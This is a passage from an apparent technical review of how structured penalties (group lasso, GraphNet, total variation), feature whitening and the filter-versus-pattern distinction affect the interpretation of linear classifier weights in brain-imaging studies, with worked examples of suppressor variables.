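Suppose features 1 and 2 form one group and features 3 and 4 another. The weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) have the same L1 and L2 penalties. But the group lasso penalty is √2 ≈ 1.41 for the first and 1 + 1 = 2 for the second, so it favors using both members of one group over one member of each. Like the L1 penalty, each group's term has a kink at zero, so the method can remove an entire group. The weights in a group it keeps are usually all non-zero. When the groups are gene pathways, a reader learns which pathways the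 classifier uses, but the selection doesn't single out any gene within them.

In *Continuation of Nesterov's Smoothing for Regression with Structured Sparsity in High-Dimensional Neuroimaging*, Hadj-Selem, Löfstedt and colleagues (2016) argue against averaging the voxels of brain images within each region of an anatomical atlas and training on the averages, because the area that predicts a disease may not coincide with any region in the atlas. They cite a comparison in which classifiers trained on voxels did better than classifiers trained on regional averages. They want training to find the regions, which a penalty on differences between the weights of neighbouring voxels can make possible.

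Grosenick, Klingenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Interpretable Whole-Brain Prediction Analysis with GraphNet*, add such a term to the L1 penalty. The analyst draws a graph that connects related features, and the penalty becomes

λ₁ × (sum of |wⱼ|) + λ_G × (sum over connected pairs of (wᵢ − wⱼ)²).

The graph connected voxels that are neighbours in space or time, but it could also represent nerve fibres that link distant parts of the brain. Because the penalty squares the differences between the weights of connected voxels, it is larger for one big jump than for several small steps that add up to the same change. Nonzero weights therefore tend to rise and fall gradually across the area they cover.

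### Total variation and maps made of blocks

Total variation (TV) uses the size of each difference instead of its square. For features in a row, such as measurements along a line,

TV(w) = |w₂ − w₁| + |w₃ − w₂| + … + |wₚ − wₚ₋₁|.

The weights (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) both have an L1 penalty of 3 and a sum of squares of 3, so the elastic net penalizes them equally. The first has one step up and one step down, which gives a total variation (TV) of 2. The second changes at every position and has a TV of 5.

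TV and GraphNet's penalty differ at the edge of a block. The weights (0, 0, 1, 1) rise in one jump, and (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) rise in three equal steps. Both have a TV of 1, so TV leaves sharp edges in place. The sum of squared differences is 1 for the jump but only ⅓ for the gradual rise, so GraphNet's penalty pushes the weights towards a gradual rise. TV also sets many differences to exactly zero, for the same reason that the L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, and this produces blocks of equal weight.

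In a brain image, each voxel has neighbours in three directions. If dₓ, d_y and d_z are the differences between a voxel's weight and those of the next voxels along the three axes, then

TV(w) = sum over voxels of √(dₓ² + d_y² + d_z²).

Eight voxels, each with a weight of 1/8 on a background of zeros, have a TV of about 4.7 if they are far apart and about 2.6 if they form a 2 × 2 × 2 cube. The formula has the same form as the group lasso, with the three differences at each voxel as a group, so all three tend to become zero together.

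A total variation (TV) penalty alone does not shorten the list of voxels, since a map with the same non-zero weight everywhere has a TV of zero. Analysts who want a background of exact zeros add an L1 penalty, and often an L2 penalty too. Using all three means choosing three penalty strengths instead of one.

### Training with a total variation penalty

Ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the objective fastest, needs a slope at every point. The L1 and TV penalties have kinks where there is none. With the L1 penalty the solution is simple: take a gradient step on the loss alone, then correct the weights for the penalty. The correction, called a proximal step, finds the weights v that minimise

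½ × (squared distance between v and the current weights) + (step size × λ) × penalty(v).

For L1 this is the soft thresholding described earlier. TV has no comparable formula, because changing one voxel's weight alters its differences from its neighbours.

Michel, Gramfort and colleagues (2011), in *Total variation regularization for fMRI-based prediction of behaviour*, solved this with two nested loops. The outer loop takes gradient steps on the loss. After each one, an inner loop approximates the proximal step, which amounts to removing noise from a three-dimensional image. The inner loop stops when the duality gap is small enough. This gap is an upper limit on how far the objective is from its best possible value, and software can calculate it without knowing that value. To save time, each inner loop starts from the result of the previous one.

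Dubois and colleagues warn that if the inner loop handles the L1 penalty as well, an approximate answer may lose the exact zeros. Their algorithm, CONESTA, keeps soft thresholding for L1 and rounds off the kink in TV instead. For features in a row, it replaces the size |d| of each difference by

- d²/(2μ) if |d| is at most μ,
- |d| − μ/2 otherwise,

where μ is a small positive number. The rounded penalty has a slope everywhere, so it can join the loss in the gradient step. At μ = 0.1, for instance, a difference of 1 costs 0.95 instead of 1. A smaller μ gives a better approximation but forces the algorithm to take smaller steps.

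CONESTA therefore starts with a large μ and reduces it in stages. In the version that Hadj-Selem and colleagues describe, the algorithm ends each stage by computing a duality gap, which shows how far the weights may still be from the optimum. It then sets the next target at half that gap, calculates the μ that should reach it in the fewest steps, and continues from the current weights. The final map has exact zeros, but the weights within a block are only nearly equal because the TV term is slightly smoothed.

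Hadj-Selem and colleagues compared the methods on brain scans of 199 people, with 286,214 voxels each. To reach an error of 0.001 in the objective, the nested loops took 4.4 times as long as CONESTA, and one form of smoothing with a fixed μ took almost 17 times as long. In the same experiment, when the objective was still 0.01 above its minimum, the correlation between the current map and the final one was only 0.45, so a map from software that stops too early can differ greatly from the one determined by the penalty and the data. Stopping at a duality gap of 0.001 gave a correlation of 0.97, after less than 30 minutes of computation.

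### What the early brain-imaging studies found

Michel and colleagues were the first to apply TV to functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. Ten volunteers looked at objects of four shapes, each in three sizes. The data for each person consisted of 72 images with about 70,000 voxels each. The researchers trained linear models to predict an object's size and classifiers to identify its shape.

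When they trained and tested on the same person, TV explained 92% of the variance in size, compared with 90% for the elastic net and 82% for a support vector machine (another method for fitting linear models). The difference from the elastic net was not statistically significant. For people whose data the model had not seen, the figures were 84%, 78% and 77%. Michel and colleagues attribute the larger gain over the elastic net to brains never lining up perfectly, which makes a region more likely than a single voxel to match from one person to the next. TV identified shapes correctly 46.7% of the time and the support vector machine 48.3%, compared with 25% for guessing.

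The maps differed more than the predictions did. For object size, the elastic net kept 21 voxels scattered over the occipital cortex, the area at the back of the brain that processes vision. TV produced three main clusters in the same area, with 25, 103 and 193 voxels. These clusters also resembled the map from testing each voxel separately for a link with size. Those tests use no spatial penalty, so the agreement is evidence that the clusters are in roughly the right place.

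It is less clear that the maps are interpretable. Michel and colleagues expected the brain's code for objects to occupy a few connected clusters, and they call such maps interpretable "as they fulfill our hypothesis on the spatial layout of neural coding". By that definition, a method that always produces clusters always produces interpretable maps, whether or not the brain is organised that way. In their simulation, TV recovered the true weights well and the elastic net found only some of them, but the true weights formed four small cubes of constant weight, the arrangement that TV favours.

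Grosenick and colleagues tested GraphNet on a shopping task. In the scanner, 25 people saw 80 products one at a time, each followed by its price, and chose whether to buy each one. They had $40 to spend, and two randomly chosen decisions were binding. The classifier predicted each choice from the activity of 26,630 voxels at seven points in time, or 186,410 features. The researchers then tested it on 17 new people, who did the task with different products more than three years later.

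The lasso correctly predicted 58.4% of the new people's 322 choices, the elastic net 64.3%, plain GraphNet 64.6% and a support vector machine 65.8%. The best version of GraphNet reached 67.1%. It limits the influence of outlying measurements and, like the adaptive lasso, gives each weight its own L1 penalty. With 322 choices, the standard error of each figure is about 2.6 percentage points, so only the lasso is clearly less accurate than the others. When the researchers tuned the penalties by leaving out one person at a time instead of five, plain GraphNet rose to 67.7% and the best version to 69.8%, compared with 65.2% for the support vector machine.

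Grosenick and colleagues considered the maps more important than the gain in accuracy. They wanted maps that researchers could read without choosing an arbitrary threshold for displaying weights. They took the median of each weight across the 25 rounds of cross-validation, so a voxel appeared only if its weight was non-zero in more than half of the rounds. In the resulting map, the nucleus accumbens, which earlier studies had linked to expected rewards, had positive weights from the moment the product appeared. Positive weights in the medial prefrontal cortex began only when the price appeared. Both findings matched earlier analyses of these areas. The map also included the posterior cingulate cortex, which the earlier analyses had not examined. No area had predictive weights during the pause after each choice, as one would hope.

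These results are better evidence than a tidy map alone, because the penalty did not encode the order of events in the task. It favoured similar weights at neighbouring places and times, but did not favour the nucleus accumbens over other areas or the product display over the pause.

### Whitening reverses the elastic net's preference

Petiton, Grigis and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach to the same problem, correlated brain regions, in *Improving Clinical Interpretability of Linear Neuroimaging Models Through Feature Whitening*. They argue that when the left and right halves of a structure vary together, their weights mostly reflect what the two have in common. To separate the two contributions, they remove correlations from the features before training.

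Whitening replaces correlated features with uncorrelated ones, each with variance 1. For two standardised features with correlation r, the version that Petiton and colleagues use divides their sum by √(1 + r) and their difference by √(1 − r), then converts the results back into two features. At r = 0.8, it divides the sum by 1.34 and the difference by 0.45, so it reduces what the features share and magnifies how they differ. Of all whitening methods, this one keeps the new features closest to the originals.

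The researchers measured the volumes of grey matter and cerebrospinal fluid in 140 brain regions in each person. They then whitened two kinds of feature pairs. Grey matter and fluid in the same region tend to move in opposite directions in everyone, and the researchers removed this correlation completely. The link between left and right may itself differ between patients and healthy people, so they whitened those pairs only partly, using 0.3 of the full transformation and 0.7 of the original features. They trained a logistic regression with an L2 penalty on the new features and converted its weights back to weights on the original features.

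They tried this on 861 people, 44% of whom had bipolar disorder, and on 604 people, 46% of whom had schizophrenia. Whitening hardly changed the predictions. For a randomly chosen patient and healthy person, the original classifier gave the patient the higher score 76.4% of the time for bipolar disorder and 81.7% for schizophrenia. After whitening, the figures were 76.2% and 81.0%.

The list of the most important regions changed a great deal after whitening. In the original schizophrenia classifier, the four largest weights belonged to the grey matter of the right and left pallidum and the right and left putamen, two structures deep in the brain. In the whitened version, the right pallidum and right putamen still had the two largest weights, but the left ones had dropped out of the top seven. Most of the others in the top seven were new, including fluid volumes near the left hippocampus and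 the cerebellum. For bipolar disorder, three of the original top seven remained.

A short derivation explains why the left-hand partners lost weight. Let R be the correlation matrix of the standardised features x. Full whitening gives new features z = R^(−1/2)x, and a classifier with weights v on them has the score v·z. The same score in terms of x has the weights w = R^(−1/2)v, so v = R^(1/2)w. The L2 penalty on the new weights is therefore

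v₁² + … + vₚ² = wᵀRw,

which for two features equals w₁² + w₂² + 2r·w₁w₂. At r = 0.8, the weights (1, 1) cost 3.6 and (1, −1) cost only 0.4. An ordinary L2 penalty charges 2 for either. Ridge regression after full whitening thus discourages weights of the same sign on positively correlated features, whereas the elastic net pushes such weights towards each other. Partial whitening has the same tendency in a weaker form. With the 0.3 setting, the two costs are about 2.3 and 1.1.

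With a squared-error loss, penalising wᵀRw, the variance of the score, multiplies every unpenalised weight by the same factor, 1/(1 + λ₂). In the example from the table, full whitening with λ₂ = 1 gives weights of −0.14 and 0.36, where an ordinary L2 penalty gave 0.06 and 0.23. The first feature again has a negative weight, although it rises with the label. When the two features are near-duplicates, r is close to 1 and the penalty is close to (w₁ + w₂)². The penalty is then almost the same for every split of a given total, including splits with large weights of opposite sign, so the split is again arbitrary, as it was before the elastic net was used.

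Petiton and colleagues conclude that whitening made the weights more interpretable, because the new rankings agreed better with meta-analyses by ENIGMA, an international consortium that pools brain scans. For bipolar disorder, the correlation with ENIGMA's ranking of cortical regions rose significantly. For schizophrenia, some regions known from the literature moved up, but the overall correlation remained insignificant, which they attribute to differences between the brain atlases. ENIGMA's rankings are marginal, meaning that they show how much each region, considered by itself, differs between patients and healthy people. Nothing in the derivation suggests that wᵀRw should in general bring weights closer to such a ranking. The researchers also expect that whitening all features together would give results close to the patterns of Haufe and colleagues. That seems doubtful for the converted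 weights, since in the squared-error case they are just the unpenalised weights scaled down.

### How much of the map comes from the penalty

The main objection to structured penalties is that the map partly reflects the assumption built into the penalty. Grosenick and colleagues make this assumption explicit. Minimising the loss plus a penalty is equivalent to finding the most probable weights given the data and a prior in which a weight vector's probability is proportional to e^(−penalty). GraphNet's penalty therefore corresponds to a prior belief that most weights are zero and that neighbouring weights are similar.

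Michel and colleagues' study of single individuals fitted about 70,000 weights to 72 images, too few for the data to outweigh the prior belief. The weights can change in almost 70,000 independent directions without changing the score of any training image, and the choice among these possibilities depends only on the penalty. A map of the weights would therefore show blocks and smooth slopes even if the brain's true pattern were scattered.

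Defenders can reply that cross-validation tests the assumption, because a penalty that imposed a false structure should make predictions for new people worse. Grosenick and colleagues varied the strengths of the sparsity and smoothness parts of their penalty and found that accuracy was best when both were used. This is reasonable evidence that smoothness helps prediction in the shopping data.

However, quite different maps often have almost the same accuracy. When Michel and colleagues varied the strength of the TV penalty, λ, the accuracy for new people stayed almost constant as λ rose a thousandfold, from 0.0005 to 0.5. In the maps they show, the weights gathered into fewer clusters as λ increased. They chose λ = 0.05 for all further analyses, partly to save computing time. The prediction results therefore give little reason to believe in three clusters rather than, say, six. In the whitening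 study, two classifiers of almost equal accuracy also had largely different top-seven lists.

Evidence from stability has the same weakness. Hadj-Selem and colleagues predicted scores on a test of cognitive decline from brain scans, training on five overlapping subsets of the data. With the elastic net alone, no voxel in the hippocampus, an area that Alzheimer's disease damages early, was non-zero in more than three of the five maps. With TV added, hippocampal voxels were non-zero in all five. Clinicians would want this consistency, but a strong penalty makes maps more alike partly because the same penalty is applied each time, and all five maps can show the same block with the wrong edges.

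None of this affects the model question, and blocks make a map easier to take in. The problem comes when a reader treats a block's shape as a finding about the brain. A cluster's approximate location has good support if separate tests of each voxel find the signal in the same place, as they did for object size. Its sharp borders and uniform weight have much less support, because TV would tend to produce them anyway. A region's absence from the map is also weak evidence, because the right hippocampus disappeared from the map of the Alzheimer's scans when Dubois and colleagues added an L1 penalty to L2 and TV. Haufe and colleagues go further and argue that no penalty can make the weights themselves show reliably where the signal is.

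## The view that weights must be converted into patterns first

A good linear classifier uses some weights to pick up the signal that separates the classes and others to cancel disturbances. Haufe and colleagues give an example with two measurement channels, such as two electrodes on the head. One records x₁ = s + d, where s is the brain signal of interest and d is a disturbance such as the heartbeat. The other records only the disturbance, so x₂ = d. The rule x₁ − x₂ recovers s perfectly, with weights of 1 and −1. The weights are equal in magnitude although x₂ contains none of the signal, so a large weight does not show that a channel contains the signal. The two weights support only the conclusion that at least one of the channels does.

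The feature x₂ is a suppressor, meaning it has no link to the label but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Its weight is part of the best possible rule rather than a training error, so training on more data would not remove it.

Suppressors can arise wherever a measurement has a baseline. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes a disease that is associated with blood pressure but not with age. Healthy blood pressure rises with age, so a reading of 150 is stronger evidence of the disease at 30 than at 80, and a good classifier corrects for this by giving age a negative weight. A doctor who reads the weights might wrongly conclude that the disease becomes rarer with age. Measurements over time can have the same problem. A classifier can better detect the brain's response to a picture by subtracting the activity before the picture appeared from the activity afterwards.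 The earlier period then gets a large weight, even though the brain could not yet have responded to the picture.

### A channel without information can get the larger weight

In the heartbeat example, a cautious reader might distrust the negative weight. Haufe and colleagues therefore give another example, in which the suppressor has a positive weight and the larger one. The two features average (1.5, 0) in the positive class and (−1.5, 0) in the negative class. Within each class they follow a normal distribution with the covariance matrix

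Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The variances of x₁ and x₂ are 1.02 and 0.15. Their covariance, the average product of their deviations from the class averages, is −0.30. Since x₂ has the same distribution in both classes, a classifier that used x₂ alone could only guess.

For normally distributed classes with equal covariance, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) gives the best possible rule. Its weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹ times the difference between the class averages. Here that difference is (3, 0) and Σ⁻¹ is [0.15, 0.30; 0.30, 1.02]/0.063, so the weights are (0.45, 0.90)/0.063, or about (7.1, 14.3). The second channel, which has no class information, has twice the weight of the first.

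The covariance explains why. When x₂ is one unit above its average, x₁ is on average 0.30/0.15 = 2 units below its class average, and adding 2x₂ to the score offsets this. The noise variance falls from 1.02 for x₁ alone to 1.02 + 4 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.42 for x₁ + 2x₂, while the class averages stay 3 units apart, so the error rate drops from about 7% to about 1%.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the general formula for two features of this kind. If c is the correlation between the features within a class, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations there, then

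w₂/w₁ = −c × s₁/s₂.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* concludes that linear models can give arbitrarily high weights to features with no link to the label. With two features, however, such a feature can get the larger weight only because of the units in which the features are measured. Multiplied by the features' standard deviations, the weights in the example are 1.81 for x₁ and 0.77 for x₂, the suppressor. The formula implies that the suppressor's rescaled weight can never be the larger one.

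With more features, rescaling doesn't help. Suppose ten electrodes each record the signal, the heartbeat and a little noise of their own, and an eleventh records only the heartbeat. The best rule averages the ten, giving each a weight of 0.1, and subtracts the eleventh with a weight of −1. If the signal and the heartbeat vary equally, the eleventh electrode's weight is about seven times as large as any other, even after rescaling.

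### From the filter to the pattern

Haufe and colleagues call a weight vector used in this way a filter, because it extracts a signal from the features. A model that computes the signal from the features is a backward model:

ŝ = w·x.

A forward model goes in the other direction and describes the features as the result of the signal:

x = aŝ + ε.

The vector a is the pattern. Its entry aⱼ gives the average change in feature j when the signal rises by one unit, and ε is the part of the features that the signal does not explain. Haufe and colleagues argue that a researcher who wants to know where a signal appears should look at a rather than w.

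A classifier provides only w, but there is a formula for obtaining a. In its general form it covers several signals at once. The columns of a matrix W are then the filters, the columns of A are the patterns, and the two models become ŝ = Wᵀx and x = Aŝ + ε. The theorem assumes that no extracted signal is a linear combination of the others, and that ε is uncorrelated with the extracted signals. Only one matrix A then fits:

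A = Σₓ W Σŝ⁻¹,

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features over the whole dataset and Σŝ is that of the extracted signals.

The proof is short if all variables have mean zero. Multiplying both sides of x = Aŝ + ε by ŝᵀ and averaging over the data gives ΣₓW on the left, because ŝᵀ = xᵀW. The right side becomes AΣŝ, because ε is uncorrelated with ŝ. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of Σŝ then gives the formula. Such a forward model always exists, because if ε is defined as x − Aŝ with this A, its covariance with ŝ is ΣₓW − AΣŝ, which is zero.

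For a single classifier, the formula reduces to

aⱼ = covariance of feature j with the score / variance of the score.

In the example, the distance between the classes adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of x₁, so Σₓ = [3.27, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]. Multiplying this by the weights (1, 2) gives (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0). Dividing by the variance of the score, which is also 2.67, gives the pattern (1, 0), which correctly shows that only the first channel contains the signal. The within-class covariance Σ gives the same direction, since Σ times (1, 2) is (0.42, 0). Filter and pattern are proportional when the features are standardised and uncorrelated, but Haufe and colleagues note that brain recordings hardly ever have uncorrelated channels.

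Every filter has a pattern, so even a useless classifier has one. The theorem guarantees that the pattern describes the signal the filter extracts, but this may not be the signal the researcher is looking for. Haufe and colleagues therefore suggest checking a classifier's accuracy on new data before interpreting its pattern.

They also compared filters and patterns on real recordings. A volunteer sat with closed eyes in a parked car for five minutes while 59 electrodes recorded the brain's electrical activity. They extracted five signals with strong alpha rhythms (8 to 13 cycles per second). Researchers can calculate from physics how the activity of a single small source in the brain spreads to the electrodes, so they tested how well one source could explain each filter and each pattern. The correlation with the best prediction was 0.96 to 0.98 for the patterns and only 0.27 to 0.56 for the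 filters. All five filters had their largest weights over the centre of the head, although three of the rhythms came from the back. This is good evidence that filters are a poor guide to location, but the conditions were favourable because electrical signals in the head add up linearly, as the forward model assumes. Other kinds of data may not.

### A sparse filter can have a pattern without zeros

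Haufe and colleagues object to the penalties of the previous two views because these penalties act on the filter, whereas the analyst's assumptions usually concern the pattern. A researcher may have good reason to believe that a mental process involves only a few brain areas, but the best filter may not be sparse, because it may also need weights elsewhere to cancel noise. A total variation penalty has a similar problem, because even if the signal occupies one compact block, the best filter may need isolated weights far from it.

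The two-channel example shows that either a filter or its pattern can have a zero where the other does not. The filter (1, 2) has no zeros, but its pattern (1, 0) has one. If a penalty removes x₂, the filter becomes (1, 0) and its pattern is (3.27, −0.30)/3.27, or about (1, −0.09), which has no zeros. The pattern's entry for x₂ is small because x₂ varies little, but the correlation between x₂ and the score is −0.43. A very strong L2 penalty has almost the same effect as removing x₂, because the weights then point in the direction of the difference between the class averages, which is also (1, 0).

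This calculation also shows a weakness of patterns. The feature x₂ still has no link to the label, but its pattern entry is not zero because the score now contains noise that x₂ shares. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that if a classifier extracts the signal poorly, channels related to the remaining noise also appear in the pattern. A pattern is therefore most trustworthy when the classifier has cancelled the noise well, which a very short rule often cannot do.

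To build in the belief that a signal appears in only a few places, Haufe and colleagues propose penalising the pattern. One way is to train the classifier as usual and then find the pattern that minimises

sum over examples of (squared distance between x and aŝ) + λ(|a₁| + … + |aₚ|).

With a single signal, this problem splits into one problem per feature, and the solution moves every entry of the ordinary pattern towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.1, the pattern (1, −0.09) becomes (0.9, 0). They also suggest replacing the penalty on W during training with one on ΣₓWΣŝ⁻¹. Either method helps only if the true pattern is sparse.

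Proponents of this view do not object to penalizing the weights to improve prediction. When data are scarce, an L1 or L2 penalty often makes the extracted signal more accurate, which also improves the pattern.

Patterns also remove the arbitrary choice between duplicate features. The weights affect the pattern only through the scores, so two classifiers with the same scores on a dataset have the same pattern there. If two features are identical, the weights (c, 0), (0, c) and (c/2, c/2) all give them equal entries in the pattern. Similarly, Michel and colleagues could have changed their voxel weights in tens of thousands of directions without changing any training score, and the pattern on that data would have stayed the same. But the pattern no longer shows which duplicate the classifier uses.

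### What a pattern leaves out

For some classifiers, the pattern contains nothing that the researcher could not have calculated without a classifier. Least-squares regression without a penalty has the weights

w = Σₓ⁻¹ × (covariances of the features with the label).

Multiplying the weights by Σₓ cancels the inverse, so the pattern is proportional to each feature's covariance with the label. In the special case of LDA, the pattern is proportional to the difference between the class averages. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, the pattern adds nothing to what separate tests of each feature would show, even though combining the features improves the prediction.

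The equivalence is not exact for logistic regression or penalized classifiers, and the difference can then be informative. In the example with the filter (1, 0), x₂ has a covariance of −0.30 with the score but zero with the label, which shows that the score contains noise the classifier could have removed. Patterns are also useful when there is no label, as with the alpha rhythms.

Patterns treat features one at a time, so they can be used to answer the marginal question. When two brain processes usually occur together, the pattern of one also marks the places where the other appears, and Haufe and colleagues do not think data analysis can show whether the connection is natural or a product of the experiment's design. The size of an entry also depends on the feature's units, so a muscle artefact with a large amplitude and a slight correlation with the task can have a larger entry than a weak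 brain signal that follows the task closely. Dividing each entry by the feature's standard deviation makes the entries comparable.

A pattern also doesn't describe how the classifier works, as the weights do. Using the pattern (1, 0) to score new cases would give an error rate of about 7% instead of 1%. The pattern also doesn't show that a mistake in recording x₂ changes the output. If Σₓ is invertible, multiplying the pattern by Σₓ⁻¹ recovers the weights up to scale, but computing Σₓ requires the data.

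### A minimum standard for calling a feature important

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, turned the argument into a test for any method that rates the importance of features. They distinguish the features that influence the model from the features that are statistically dependent on the label. In the heartbeat example, the former are x₁ and x₂ and the latter only x₁. They propose that a method should call a feature important only if it depends on the label. Later papers name this the statistical association property (SAP):

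if a method gives feature j significant importance, then feature j and the label are statistically dependent.

The property is a necessary condition and not a full definition of importance. A method that never marked any feature would satisfy it.

The weights of a linear model don't have this property. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues calculated how other methods treat two features when the classifier is the best possible one. The pattern gives the suppressor exactly zero, but several popular methods for explaining complicated models, including LIME and the usual version of SHAP, give it a non-zero value whenever the features are correlated within the classes. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge a limit of their analysis, which is that real suppressors are rarely quite unrelated to the label, and it is unclear how much importance a suppressor should have if it contains a trace of the signal.

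In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, published in its final form in April 2026, Haufe, Wilming and others extend the criticism to models called inherently interpretable, including sparse linear models and decision trees. The same weights can play different roles in different data. Weights of 1 and 1 add up two separate pieces of evidence if the features are independent, but cancel noise if the features share it with opposite signs. No one can tell which is happening from the weights alone, however few there are. Haufe and colleagues accept that sparsity reduces the number of features to investigate, but any remaining feature may be a suppressor.

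This argument only partly undermines the view that short rules are readable. Rudin's claim that people can see what a scoring system computes still holds, because it is about the model. Tibshirani's hope that the lasso finds the features with the strongest effects is justified only under further assumptions. The argument also weakens a common way of checking models, in which an expert looks for weights that contradict medical knowledge. The doctor in the blood pressure example might reject a good classifier because its weight on age is negative.

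Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, extend patterns to generalised additive models (GAMs). A GAM replaces each term wⱼxⱼ in the score with a curve fⱼ(xⱼ), so that the risk of death, for instance, can rise at both very low and very high blood pressure. Readers usually take a curve that is not flat as evidence that the feature is related to the outcome, but suppressors also have such curves. In their method, PatternGAM, the counterpart of a pattern entry is

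covariance of fⱼ(xⱼ) with the score / variance of the score.

If the score is the sum of the curves, these entries add up to 1, and each entry is its feature's share of the score's variance. For a linear model, the entry for feature j is wⱼaⱼ, which gives 1 × 1 = 1 and 2 × 0 = 0 in the two-channel example.

The curves can have very different scales, which makes the entries hard to compare. In slides from March 2026, Clark and colleagues add a step. For each feature, they train a logistic regression that predicts the label from fⱼ(xⱼ) alone, and they use the regression's weight to stretch, flatten or flip the curve. The curve of a pure suppressor becomes flat. The shape of each curve thus comes from the model, while its size and direction come from a one-feature comparison with the label.

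Clark and colleagues applied the method to predictions of death in MIMIC-IV, a large database of hospital records, and distinguished three ways in which the usual reading of a curve can mislead:

- A classical suppressor tells the model nothing about mortality by itself, but the model uses it.
- A negative suppressor is somewhat informative, but the model uses it in the opposite direction.
- An indirect cause predicts mortality by itself, but the model hardly uses it because other features already contain the information.

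*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends patterns to explanations of single predictions by non-linear models. *cc-Shapley* (2026), by Jörg Martin and Stefan Haufe, points out that measures that evaluate features one at a time have the statistical association property but miss information that exists only in combinations of features. In the earlier example of the two coin flips, a method with this property cannot assign importance to either coin, although together they determine the label.

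### Whether the model really uses a suppressor

Defenders of weights reply that the model does use the suppressor. Setting the weight of x₂ to zero in the two-channel example raises the error rate from about 1% to 7%. Keeping the weight but shuffling the values of x₂ among the examples raises it to about 12%, because the score then contains noise from both x₁ and x₂. Researchers often test explanations by removing the features that a method identifies as important and checking whether the predictions get worse, and by that standard it is correct to call x₂ important.

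Haufe and colleagues dispute what "use" means, not these effects. *Explainable AI needs formalization* makes the point with a simpler example. The target Y and a feature X₂ are independent, and the other feature is X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model adds the two features, so its output is X₁ + X₂ = Y, which is always correct. This output is statistically independent of X₂, so it is odd to claim that the model bases its decisions on X₂.

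The disagreement largely disappears once we distinguish editing an input from changing the variable in the world. Suppose Y = 1 and X₂ = 3, so X₁ = −2.

| What happens | X₁ | X₂ | Model output | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Someone edits the recorded value of X₂ to 4 | −2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| X₂ itself rises to 4 before the measurement | −3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Someone forces X₁ itself to −1 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

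Editing the recorded value of X₂ changes the output by exactly as much as the weight predicts. But if X₂ itself rises, X₁ falls by the same amount and the output stays the same. No change to either feature affects Y. The weights therefore show how the model will respond to typing errors, broken sensors or tampering with a single input, but not how it will respond to a change in the patient.

In the two-channel example, even the covariance matrix does not determine how a change in the world would affect the output, because different causes of the noise can produce exactly the same data. If noise in x₂ causes the noise in x₁, raising x₂ by one unit lowers x₁ by two on average, so the average score x₁ + 2x₂ does not change. If a common source produces the noise in both channels, raising x₂ alone by one unit leaves x₁ unchanged and raises the score by two.

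The role of a feature also matters for fairness. Suppose ability does not differ between groups, but a test underestimates the ability of applicants from one group by 10 points. The best hiring rule corrects for this by adding 10 points to their scores, so it has a non-zero weight on group membership. An auditor would be right to conclude from this weight that the rule responds to group membership, but wrong to conclude that it uses membership as evidence of ability. Removing the weight would put the group at a disadvantage, although the law may not allow such a correction.

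*Feature salience* (2026) discusses a similar ambiguity in image classification. A model may use a watermark because it is more common in one class, a shortcut that can fail on new images. Or it may use the watermark only to correct for the disturbance the watermark causes. Attribution methods alone cannot distinguish the two cases, but comparing how often the watermark appears in each class of the training data can help.

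### Which causal conclusions the two kinds of model allow

A suppressor becomes related to the label once another feature is known. If x₁ = s + d and someone knows that x₁ is 5, they can infer that s is 1 when they learn that d is 4, even though s and d are independent. Statisticians call x₁ a collider because s and d both cause it. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues define suppressors in these terms, and *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* uses the same idea to determine which causal conclusions researchers can draw.

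The rules distinguish encoding models, which predict each brain feature from the experimental condition, from decoding models, which predict the condition from all the features. A feature is relevant for encoding if it is marginally associated with the condition, and relevant for decoding if it is associated with the condition given the other features. The conclusions also depend on whether the condition is a stimulus, such as a sound, which comes before the brain activity and which the experimenter can assign at random, or a response, such as a movement of the left or right hand, which comes after the activity.

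| Relevant for encoding | Relevant for decoding | If the condition is a stimulus | If the condition is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Effect of the stimulus | Possible cause of the response |
| Yes | No | Indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but provides context | Not a cause, but provides context |
| No | No | Neither | Neither |

A decoding model alone does not justify any of the conclusions in the last two columns. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* proves this with two counterexamples. In the first, a stimulus and an unrelated brain process X₂ both influence X₁. X₂ then helps to decode the stimulus by cancelling variation in X₁, but it is not an effect of the stimulus. In the second, the stimulus influences X₁, and X₁ influences X₂. X₂ is then an effect of the stimulus, but a decoding model can leave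 it out because it adds nothing to the prediction once X₁ is known.

Features that are relevant only for decoding are the suppressors. Sebastian Weichwald and colleagues, who drew up the rules, prefer to say that these features provide "brain state context" rather than call them confounds, as other researchers had. Such a feature must influence other measured features or share a cause with them, so finding one reveals something about how brain processes are connected.

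Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to electrical brain recordings from people who either rested or planned to reach for a target on a screen. Comparing the two models suggested that the instruction to plan directly affected rhythms of 8 to 14 cycles per second over movement or visual areas. Activity in the precuneus and the anterior cingulate cortex also changed, but apparently only because other brain processes influenced it. An effect is "direct" here if no other measured feature lies between the instruction and the rhythm, so a recording with more features might change which effects count as direct.

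Haufe and colleagues' formula fits into this scheme because it turns a linear decoding model into an encoding model, so a researcher can fill in the first two columns of the table. This requires zero covariance to imply independence, which holds for jointly normal variables but not in general. The rules also assume that the researcher knows which features are independent of the condition, both on their own and given the other features. Neither a failure to find an association in a small dataset nor a zero weight from an L1 penalty establishes this.

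## The view that only stable or error-controlled selections count

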